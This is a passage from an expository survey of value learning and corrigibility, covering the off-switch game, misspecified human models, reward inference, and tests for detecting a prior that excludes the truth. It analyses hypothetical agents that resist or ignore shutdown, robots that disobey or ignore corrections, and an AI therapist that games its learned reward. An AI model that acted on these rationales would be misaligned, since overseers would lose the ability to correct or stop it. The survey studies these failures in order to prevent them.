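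In replies that Astral Codex Ten printed alongside Yudkowsky's, Russell is less conciliatory and rejects the complaint that learning values merely moves the problem up a level. If someone is asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, he argues, writing down a correct algorithm is real progress over guessing. Yudkowsky agrees that a procedure for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but says this doesn't help with shutdown if the procedure learns the wrong thing.

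Russell also denies that his agent would become certain of a terrible objective. In his account, the agent starts from a weak prior, converges gradually, and asks permission in the meantime. He argues that the paperclip story works only if the designer has given zero probability to every objective that doesn't involve paperclips. Yudkowsky replies that his argument doesn't require the agent to be certain, because it stops exploring once it expects no more useful evidence, and then acts on the average of the objectives it hasn't ruled out. He believes that for any prior or learning rule anyone can currently state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

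Russell is more hopeful about near misses. If the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the value, he thinks they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Neither man offers a way to estimate how close the prior would come to the true objective, and the dispute largely depends on that. Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

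In his last reply, Russell returns to the off-switch game and treats "do nothing and keep observing" as the action the agent is considering. He says the agent should propose this action and let people decide, unless it already knows what they will say. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no issue.

Under both U₂ and U₃, people get 100 if the agent stays on to learn and 60 if it doesn't, so it expects them to agree to its staying on whichever is true. If it is certain that they never err, a refusal to let it do so has probability zero under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. If it thinks they err 1% of the time, a refusal has a probability of 1% under both, so its beliefs don't change and it stays on, much as Carey's faulty agent ignored its orders. The "wait" option that repaired the repeated game in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* does not help, because the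 agent expects people to choose "wait" under either hypothesis and treats "off" as a mistake. A refusal can change the agent's beliefs only if the agent assigns some probability to a hypothesis under which keeping it running is a bad idea.

### What depends on a wrong prior

The refusal doesn't depend on a mistaken prior. The agent only has to expect that it will learn well and then outperform whatever people would do instead. An agent with a perfect prior would also average over the uncertainty it couldn't resolve and resist having that prior replaced. A mistaken prior is needed only for the claim that people are worse off as a result. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* also attributes the harm to the mistaken prior, and adds that even irrational people would mostly be fine if the agent knew exactly how they were irrational.

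This leaves designers with a practical choice, because they don't know whether their prior is right. Let m be the probability that the prior excludes the truth badly enough for the agent, once it finishes learning, to produce an outcome worth −1,000. Otherwise the agent achieves 100. People on their own achieve 60, as before. Suppose that with a working off switch, people would always stop a bad agent but would also wrongly stop a good one 10% of the time.

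| | Prior is right | Prior is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that resists shutdown | 100 | −1,000 |
| Agent that accepts shutdown | 96 | 60 |

The switch lowers the payoff by 4 if the prior is right and raises it by 1,060 if the prior is wrong, so it is worth having whenever m is above about 0.4%. With a near miss of the kind Russell has in mind, the −1,000 becomes 99.9 and the switch has no value. Vendrov's reply therefore justifies giving up the switch only for designers who are extremely confident in their prior or confident that its errors are small.

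The agent cannot make this calculation because it gives no probability to the case in the right-hand column. Yudkowsky would like an agent that could make it and, when people try to shut it down, would conclude that even its fully updated beliefs will turn out worse than people's own judgement. But to the agent, an attempted shutdown is just another observation. It will update on it and then, like any ordinary decision-maker, expect that acting on its new beliefs is a good idea.

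The closest parallel Yudkowsky can find is Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. You must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you choose the wrong city. Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent a person who believes this about their own choice, but it is unclear whether any of them is useful to designers.

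## Missing features and mistaken models of human behaviour

An agent that is uncertain about the reward can be wrong about what people might want, or about how their wishes lead to their behaviour. Leaving out something people care about causes a fairly predictable kind of damage. The effects of a wrong model of human behaviour are harder to assess, and researchers disagree about how accurate the model has to be.

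### Too few features or too many

Milli and colleagues studied obedience with a supervision game, in which a person orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the order or take a different action. Each action has a score on each of several features, and its reward is the weighted sum of those scores. The person knows the weights, and the robot must infer them from the orders. Each step brings a new set of actions and has no effect on later steps, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

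Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it must disobey some orders to earn more. With a correct model, the robot follows fewer orders as it learns the weights, until it follows only the optimal ones. Its advantage rises to the maximum as it does so. When the person is more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more, but it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

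The simulations used ten actions and ten features, with weights and scores drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise parameter was 2, which makes the person about 2.7 times as likely to order an action as one worth 2 points less. When the robot's model left out some of the features, the robot obeyed less than it would have with the right model, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model and still reached the maximum advantage.

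A robot never follows an order unless at least one of its hypotheses makes the ordered action optimal, which helps to explain the difference. If the robot knows about only one feature, the best action is always the one that scores highest or lowest on that feature, whatever weight the robot gives it, so the robot will follow at most two of the ten possible orders. If the person orders an action with a middling score because it does well on a feature the robot doesn't know about, the robot will refuse. With ten features and ten random actions, each action is best under some set of weights, so no order is ruled out in advance.

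The lasting loss from missing features can also be calculated in this setting. If all ten features matter equally and the robot knows k of them, it will eventually weigh those k correctly against one another, but it will achieve only √(k/10) of the reward from a perfect choice. That is 89% for a robot that knows eight features and 71% for one that knows five, and more orders will not raise either figure. A person whose own orders achieve more than 71% of the maximum should therefore prefer a blindly obedient robot to one that knows five features.

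Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This is sensible, but surplus features help only if the missing one is among them. Their simulations also gave the robot a correct model of the person's behaviour, apart from the features. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, a learner with many surplus variables and a wrong model of the noise performed badly, so extra features may be less safe when the model of human behaviour is also wrong.

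The robot in these simulations acted on the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the person's orders most probable, and used no prior. If the designer limits the size of the weights only loosely, such a robot follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order optimal. A Bayesian robot, which acts on its average estimate of the weights, may refuse such an order because its prior favours other weights. Milli and colleagues use early refusals as a sign of missing features. Bobu and colleagues later studied missing features in robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections.

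The two robots also respond differently when they misjudge how reliable the person is. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by the noise. A maximum likelihood robot that overestimates the noise by a factor of two will therefore estimate weights that are twice as large, which does not change which action it ranks highest. A Bayesian robot weighs the orders against its prior, and the noise level determines how much the orders count, so the same mistake can change what it does. In principle the Bayesian robot does better if its model is right, but it is vulnerable to more kinds of error.

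### Misreading what people do

Getting the noise level wrong is a mild error, because the robot still correctly assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes errors that are harder to undo, such as being wrong about what a person can do, what they know, or what they are planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps resetting a forgotten password, a robot that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that they prefer to reset it.

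The main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working has a utility of -1 for her, and the robot has to infer how much she values finishing. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, since a delay only makes the reward slightly smaller. Alice puts it off until the last day. After six days of watching her wait, a robot that assumes she chooses rationally, with some random noise, is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does the work, the robot's estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the robot now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A robot that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate outcomes, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

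Long-term plans cause a related problem. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. If it assigns boring work a probability of 99% each day, it fits the data better than a model that includes the real goal but assigns each day's action a probability of only 90%. Over the 100 days, the evidence favours the wrong model by about 140 to 1. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that someone who understands the goal should also be able to predict the details of how the person works. They find this reasonable, but note that models of the real mechanism have sometimes predicted worse than cruder ones.

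The robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet nearby. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks a shopper who likes flashy packaging would choose that packet 90% of the time and one who wants value for money would choose it 10% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds, three such purchases bring it to odds of 729 to 1 that the shopper likes flashy packaging. But a shopper who never noticed the cheaper packet would buy the flashy one whatever they wanted, so the purchases are not evidence for either preference.

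Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing patches of lava and a goal worth 2 points. The robot's prior included the true objective, and the simulated person always demonstrated the best route available to them. For each kind of error, the experiment used six random pairs of option lists, one for the person and one for the robot, in each of the four grids. Regret is how much less the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options:

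| Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Robot's list compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some options out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacks | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm, but the worst case in the bottom row reached 24.7. In that row, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. For example, a person who has only two routes, both bad, takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot believes they could have taken several shorter routes with even less lava, and infers that they like lava and long journeys.

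In the top two rows, the losses and gains cancel. Freedman and colleagues proved that this must happen if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely to occur with the roles swapped. Misspecification then makes no difference on average, although it can matter a great deal in a particular case. They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since this makes the disastrous combination less likely. But a long list can also include options the person never considered, which is how the robot misread the peanut shopper.

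Real people may systematically leave out options. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to understand a goal as the place to finish. The best demonstration would have avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The simulated person instead demonstrated a long route that crossed the lava, and the robot learned a badly wrong objective, with a regret of 0.666.

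### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal people's mistakes

A fixed human model is easy to get wrong, but behaviour alone is not enough for the robot to learn the human model and the objective together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The robot observes the behaviour π and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

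Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. This is true even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. As a result, however the robot acts, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest regret possible.

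The usual response to this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
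- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can generate each of these absurd explanations from the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases, including the size of each one. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, citing the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

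Suppose each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. An explanation 20 bits longer than its rival is then about a million times less probable at the start. If the two predict the same behaviour, no observation will change that ratio. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite, because someone who pursues R competently and someone who pursues −R with perfectly reversed competence behave identically, and their descriptions are about equally long.

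People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not learn from observation alone. A robot needs such assumptions too. The Boltzmann model, for example, assumes that people's mistakes are random rather than systematic. A designer therefore has to choose a human model, and it matters how much error in that model value learning can tolerate.

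### How much error the human model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors several standard models tolerate, assuming unlimited data. They test whether the learned reward function has the same optimal behaviour as the true one and, as a harder test, whether it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

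A robot that assumes people always act optimally fails both tests if its model is wrong in any way. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model passes the easier test as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward function can take any form, this robot will find one under which the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best. It therefore learns the right behaviour whenever that action is the best. This condition fails for Alice, who usually puts off her work.

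For the harder test, the person must follow the Boltzmann model, but the robot can be wrong about β. Maximal causal entropy is a related model in which people maximise reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible. Here too, the robot can be wrong only about the weight given to randomness.

None of these models is guaranteed to pass either test if the robot is wrong about how actions change the world or about the discount factor. For example, suppose entering a room earns someone 950 points and leaving it at the next step loses them 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later loss counts as 950 now, so the two cancel. The person will behave as if the room had no effect, and a robot that assumes 0.95 cannot tell whether their reward function includes these rewards and penalties. With a discount factor of 0.96, the later loss counts as 960, so entering the room loses 10 points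 overall, or 10,000 if the amounts are a thousand times larger.

Exact agreement is a demanding standard, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors can be. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all behaviour alike and 1 if they rank it in reverse. If a robot is wrong about the discount factor or how the world works, however slightly, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one. Skalse and Abate describe this distance as very large. If the person's behaviour can differ from the model in any way, even by an arbitrarily small amount, the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models cannot guarantee a distance below 1.

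That last result is less alarming than it sounds. Two people with very weak and opposite preferences behave almost identically, so a tiny error can lead the robot to mistake one for the other. The distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this mistake as a complete reversal, even though neither person would lose much by it. The result about the discount factor is harder to dismiss, because the hidden rewards can be of any size. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions the robot considers might remove the worst cases, but designers would then have to be sure they still included the true one.

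Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a negative result. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, for any recorded set of actions there is a possible person who differs from the robot's model as little as one likes but whose objective the robot gets badly wrong. This person's behaviour is unusual only at the actions the robot recorded, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues argue is unlikely in practice.

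They then prove that if log-probabilities curve downwards strongly enough as the reward parameters θ change, the average squared error in the robot's estimate is at most

(2/c) × E[D(π*‖π̃)]

Here π* is the person's real behaviour, π̃ is the robot's model of it, D is the KL divergence in a given situation, E averages over the situations the person encounters, and c measures the curvature. Halving the error in the human model halves the maximum error in the objective. The assumption roughly means that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising that reward further never makes the action more attractive again. This is often plausible, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

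They also bound the divergence caused by particular mistakes, but these bounds can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound allows a divergence of about 11. If the robot assumed the person acted completely at random, the divergence would be at most 1.6.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative. In three small grids, a simulated person overestimated their control over their movements or gave too little weight to later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to fly. The researchers also recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. In every case, the robot's estimate of the objective improved as its human model became more accurate,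 and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the estimate.

Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that it measures the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when the two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders. The experiments avoided both problems because the robot had only one number to learn, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and knew everything else about the objective. Hidden rewards like those in the room example were not possible. A narrow set of objectives makes the robot less sensitive to errors in its human model, but it is also more likely to exclude the true objective, which no human model can correct.

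Reassurance about small errors also helps little if the real errors are large, as they were in Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real Minecraft players. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming the Boltzmann model for a person with a systematic bias greatly harmed inference, both in random environments and in a driving simulation. But a robot that assumed the right type of bias and the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. For example, a designer who knows that people are short-sighted may not need to know exactly how short-sighted they are.

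### When people may or may not be teaching

People who know that a robot is learning from them may change their behaviour to teach it, as in the paperclips and staples example from the original work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that expects this can learn faster. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined what happens when the robot expects teaching but the person is just doing the task. Suppose a robot is learning whether people may walk on the grass. Someone who is not teaching might walk on the pavement even if the grass is allowed. A robot that expects teaching will reason that this person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it will become too sure that the grass is forbidden.

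The opposite mistake, in which the robot takes a teacher's behaviour literally, is never worse than expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching. The proof has two steps and applies to any game in which the human and robot share a payoff. First, a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't, by the definition of teaching. Second, a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a person who isn't teaching, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with that person.

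Milli and Dragan tested this with data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. Some people were told only to score points, and others knew that a learner would see what they did. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were only scoring points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But it also did slightly, though not statistically significantly, worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of those people. When this mixture was simulated, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90% and the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

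This is a reason to be cautious about Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy for their block-building robot, which was to have it interpret the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who places a block without thinking about the robot might push it strongly towards the wrong shape.

A more accurate model of how people teach may not solve the problem, because a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring objectives. Milli and Dragan prove this with two objectives, three actions and nine observations:

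| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen under objective 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen under objective 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, objective 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, objective 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, objective 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the actions four times the probability that model B does. But only action 2 leaves doubt about the objective, and B is better for inferring the objective from that action. Under A, action 2 is equally good evidence for either objective, while under B it favours objective 2, which was correct in two cases out of three. The combined probability of the correct objectives is 0.148 under B and 0.125 under A. This result depends on a prior that gives the objectives equal probability, although objective 2 occurs twice as often in the data. B's error happens to correct for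 that, and A would do just as well with an accurate prior.

### Treating means as ends

A person's choices also depend on what they expect to happen later. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

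Their example is a task with three stages: a long wait, an unpleasant step worth −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the wait begins again. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the wait has a 1% chance of ending at each moment. A full cycle takes 102 moments on average, so repeating it earns 999/102, or about 9.8, per moment. The agent can also stay at the unpleasant step indefinitely.

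Now suppose the agent has seen people choose the unpleasant step because it leads to the goal, and has learned to value the step itself at 50. Staying there appears to earn 50 per moment, while completing the cycle appears to earn only 1,050/102, or about 10.3. The agent therefore stays at the unpleasant step forever and earns −1 per moment, the lowest possible return. The same happens with any learned value above about 9.9, which is less than 1% of the goal's value.

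Learning rewards from people's comparisons can produce this error. The usual method assumes that people judge each short clip of behaviour by the reward earned within it. Marklund and colleagues study people who also consider what each clip is likely to lead to. They prove that if the clips are single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward for each state is its future prospects plus a constant, rather than the reward for being there. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the two.

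Something similar happened to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned reward rose as the agent climbed. The agent went to the top and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem wherever the agent cannot reach the real goal often but can easily repeat a promising step towards it. However, their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-stage example.

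They also describe two hypothetical cases. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn to value getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, an exercise that human therapists use early in treatment. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the AI could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never moving on to longer ones. In the other case, a person wants the agent to shut down. If the agent has learned to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it has a reason to keep taking them and never finish.

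## Detecting and repairing a prior that excludes the truth

A reward-uncertain agent can calculate the probability of each of its hypotheses, but not the probability that all of them are wrong. For example, a tidying robot might start with even odds on hypothesis A, under which its owner answers yes 80% of the time, and hypothesis B, under which the owner answers yes 30% of the time. After a hundred answers, the two probabilities still add up to one, so the robot remains certain that one of the two hypotheses is correct, whatever the answers were.

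### Certain of success in advance

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Gordon Belot (2013) argues that Bayesian reasoning requires a kind of arrogance even from agents with very broad priors. His argument draws on results from David Freedman (1963). A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if data from that hypothesis would almost surely concentrate belief around it. Every prior gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses at which it is inconsistent. For example, someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time can never learn that it has a different bias, but they give that possibility probability zero.

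For a coin or a die, a broad enough prior removes the problem. In Belot's harder example, an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is periodic. Any finite run of digits fits either answer. The agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, further digits could push its credence to either side of one half. Someone could then show it repeating digits until it leans towards "periodic", switch to a non-repeating continuation until it leans the other way, and keep alternating so that its credence never settles. If the agent isn't open-minded, then after some finite run no further digits can change its view, and it is wrong about some of the ways the sequence could continue. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, even though the agent is certain beforehand that it will succeed. An open-minded prior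 fails on typical sequences, in a topological sense of "typical".

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2015) points out that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule for adding the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities. Without that rule, an agent may doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) objects that Belot's topological standard itself demands extreme beliefs, for instance about long-run observed frequencies. According to *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022), the worry largely goes away if the agent learns from a large but finite number of observations. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* finds that non-Bayesian approaches also have problems when no method can guarantee success.

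None of these replies helps the tidying robot, whose problem is much simpler than Belot's. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) describe a closer match in *Deceptive Credences*. They call a state of the world deceptive if it leads an agent towards certainty in something false. They show that if an agent gives probability one to a claim that could be false, and gives every finite run of data nonzero probability, then every state in which the claim is false is deceptive. The tidying robot is certain that the share of yeses will settle at either 80% or 30%. If the share settles at 60%, the robot stays as certain as it would be if the claim were true.

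Gong and colleagues also argue that merely admitting it may be deceived does not help an agent. If its belief will reach certainty whatever happens, it will make the same decisions as an agent that rules deception out. A designer therefore gains nothing by having the robot admit that it might be wrong, unless some evidence or decision depends on it.

### Comparing predictions with the data

A check outside the Bayesian model can test each hypothesis against the data, instead of comparing the hypotheses with each other. Under A, the owner should accept about 80 of 100 offers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. If the owner accepts 60, that is five standard deviations too low. Under B, the expected count is 30 and the standard deviation about 4.6, so 60 is about 6.5 standard deviations too high. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence favours A over B by 6,200 to 1, but neither hypothesis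 is credible.

Statisticians call this a predictive check, and here it has to test each hypothesis separately. If the robot combined its initial beliefs into a single forecast, the forecast would have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of about 25, since half of it centres on 80 and half on 30. A count of 60 would then look unremarkable, even though it is unlikely under either hypothesis.

The difference between 60% and 80% typically reaches three standard deviations after 36 answers, and this robot typically stops asking about the papers after 45, so the check would come just in time. It would not help in unlucky runs where the robot stops asking after four initial yeses, since four yeses are unsurprising under A. A designer who checks after every answer also has to keep raising the threshold, because even if A is right, the running count will eventually stray beyond any fixed number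 of standard deviations.

A failed check shows that something is wrong with the model, but not what. An owner who has objective A but gives the opposite answer a third of the time would also say yes to 60% of offers. In that case the list of objectives contains the true one, and the model of how the owner answers is wrong.

The check that Milli and colleagues devised for their supervision game works because a robot acting on the maximum likelihood estimate obeys its first order whenever some feature weights would justify it. If any weights make the ordered action the best, scaling them up pushes that action's probability towards one, and once the probability is above a half, no other action can score higher.

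A robot receives only one first order, but it can repeat the test. During a burn-in period, it obeys every order and also works out what it would have done had that order been the first. If the robot has the right features, nearly all these choices should match the orders. If too few match, the robot infers that it is missing features and continues to obey. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, this robot did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

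The test is more sensitive when more features are missing. With ten random actions at each step, a robot that models only one of the ten features would soon fail the test, but a robot that models nine would never fail it. This is because ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they span, and every corner is best under some set of weights. The undetected loss is small in that case, since nine equally important features are enough for about 95% of the reward.

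The burn-in has little downside, because the robot can still reach its full advantage afterwards. A bigger limitation is that the test does not work for a Bayesian robot, whose prior can also cause early refusals. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could replace it. The test also assumes that the early orders resemble the later ones. If the missing feature has the same value for every action during the burn-in, it cannot affect the orders, and the robot will pass.

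### When no hypothesis explains a correction

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended a method they had introduced in 2018, which lets a robot keep checking, as it learns, whether its hypotheses can explain the person's behaviour. Designers usually fix the Boltzmann model's β in advance, but here the robot learns it together with the weights θ. When some θ fits the person's behaviour, that θ with a high β explains the behaviour well. If no θ fits, the robot can only treat the behaviour as close to random, and its belief shifts to low values of β whatever θ is. Bobu and colleagues call the estimate of β the robot's situational confidence.

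Low confidence (β) automatically limits what the robot learns. At β = 0, every θ predicts the same behaviour, so the person's actions don't change the robot's belief about θ.

The researchers asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

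| What people tried to do | In the robot's model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Nothing definite, with the lowest confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident belief that people wanted to avoid the laptop |
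| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

In the third case, some people's route around their own body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit their movements but was wrong. Others took the shortest path past their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot assigned low confidence to every explanation. In the last case, the best path under the model lowered the cup at once and then slid it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, so their movements looked like noise.

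A robot that people correct while it moves has to judge each push quickly, so Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ reflects how much people mind the effort. Suppose the robot's model includes only height above the table, and someone twists the arm to straighten a tilted cup, which also lowers the cup slightly. A much gentler push straight down would have lowered it just as far, so most of the effort looks wasted and β̂ is low. Twelve more people each gave the arm single pushes for known purposes, and β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

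The robot then scales its usual update by the probability that its features explain the push, which it estimates from β̂ and those recorded pushes. In a final study, 12 participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the new method left the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

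That last finding is to be expected, because the method stops the robot from drawing false conclusions about the table when someone straightens the cup but doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing objective from an inaccurate model of the human, and that they tested it only on simple movements with a few features.

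This method is also in tension with the off-switch game, in which a robot has no reason to defer to an owner whose β is zero. A robot that lowers β because it cannot explain its owner's behaviour may therefore conclude that the owner is not worth obeying. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should stop and ask for clarification in some settings, and could ignore the correction in others. Ignoring a puzzling push may be reasonable for a robot arm that carries cups, but ignoring an order to stop would be dangerous. The designer has to specify how the robot responds to low confidence, since maximising expected value may well favour the wrong response.

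In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues studied robots that use standard machine-learning models to learn a person's utility function from stated preferences. They proved that if the person is not fully rational, such a robot remains under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about that function. A neural network that outputs a single best estimate does not meet this condition. The condition is not sufficient, and a robot that divides its belief among several wrong objectives can meet it.

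### Perfect predictions and the wrong objective

All these checks look for behaviour that the agent predicts badly. Carey describes an agent that predicts perfectly and still does the wrong thing. At every step, a person can choose a better action, a⁺, or a worse one, a⁻. Because of a programming error, the agent treats them as a single action, a, and performs a⁻ whenever it decides on a. The person always chooses a⁺, which the agent records as a, just as it predicted, so it passes the burn-in test with a perfect score. It then performs a⁻ indefinitely, and the losses have no limit. If a⁺ is shutting down, the agent will ignore every instruction to shut down.

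Situational confidence would not reveal the error either, because the agent's model fits the person's choices perfectly. Every such check compares predictions with observations as the agent records them, so a distinction the agent does not record cannot produce a prediction error. More observations of the person choosing a⁺ would therefore not help Carey's agent, whereas more demonstrations could help in the cup study, where at least some people took a route that separated their body from the laptop.

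Belot gives a harmless version of the problem, in which someone must judge from a series of tosses whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Bayesians don't expect to succeed, because they can see that all three hypotheses make the same predictions about the tosses. Carey's agent has no such warning, because it doesn't know there are two actions to tell apart. A person watching what the agent did would notice the difference immediately. A check on outcomes by someone who doesn't rely on the agent's categories can therefore catch errors that a check on predictions would miss.

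### Adding what is missing

Once a designer or user knows what the model lacks, the agent can add it. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, built an agent that does this during a task. In their example, the agent grows barley and believes it knows the best seed and fertiliser. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent has no concept of fungus and does not know that it can spray fungicide. It has to add the fungus and the spraying to its model, work out how they relate to everything else, and revise its reward function.

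The agent adds only what the evidence requires and keeps as much as possible of what it had already inferred. In simulations on randomly generated problems, it learned the best policy even when it started out unaware of factors that the policy depended on.

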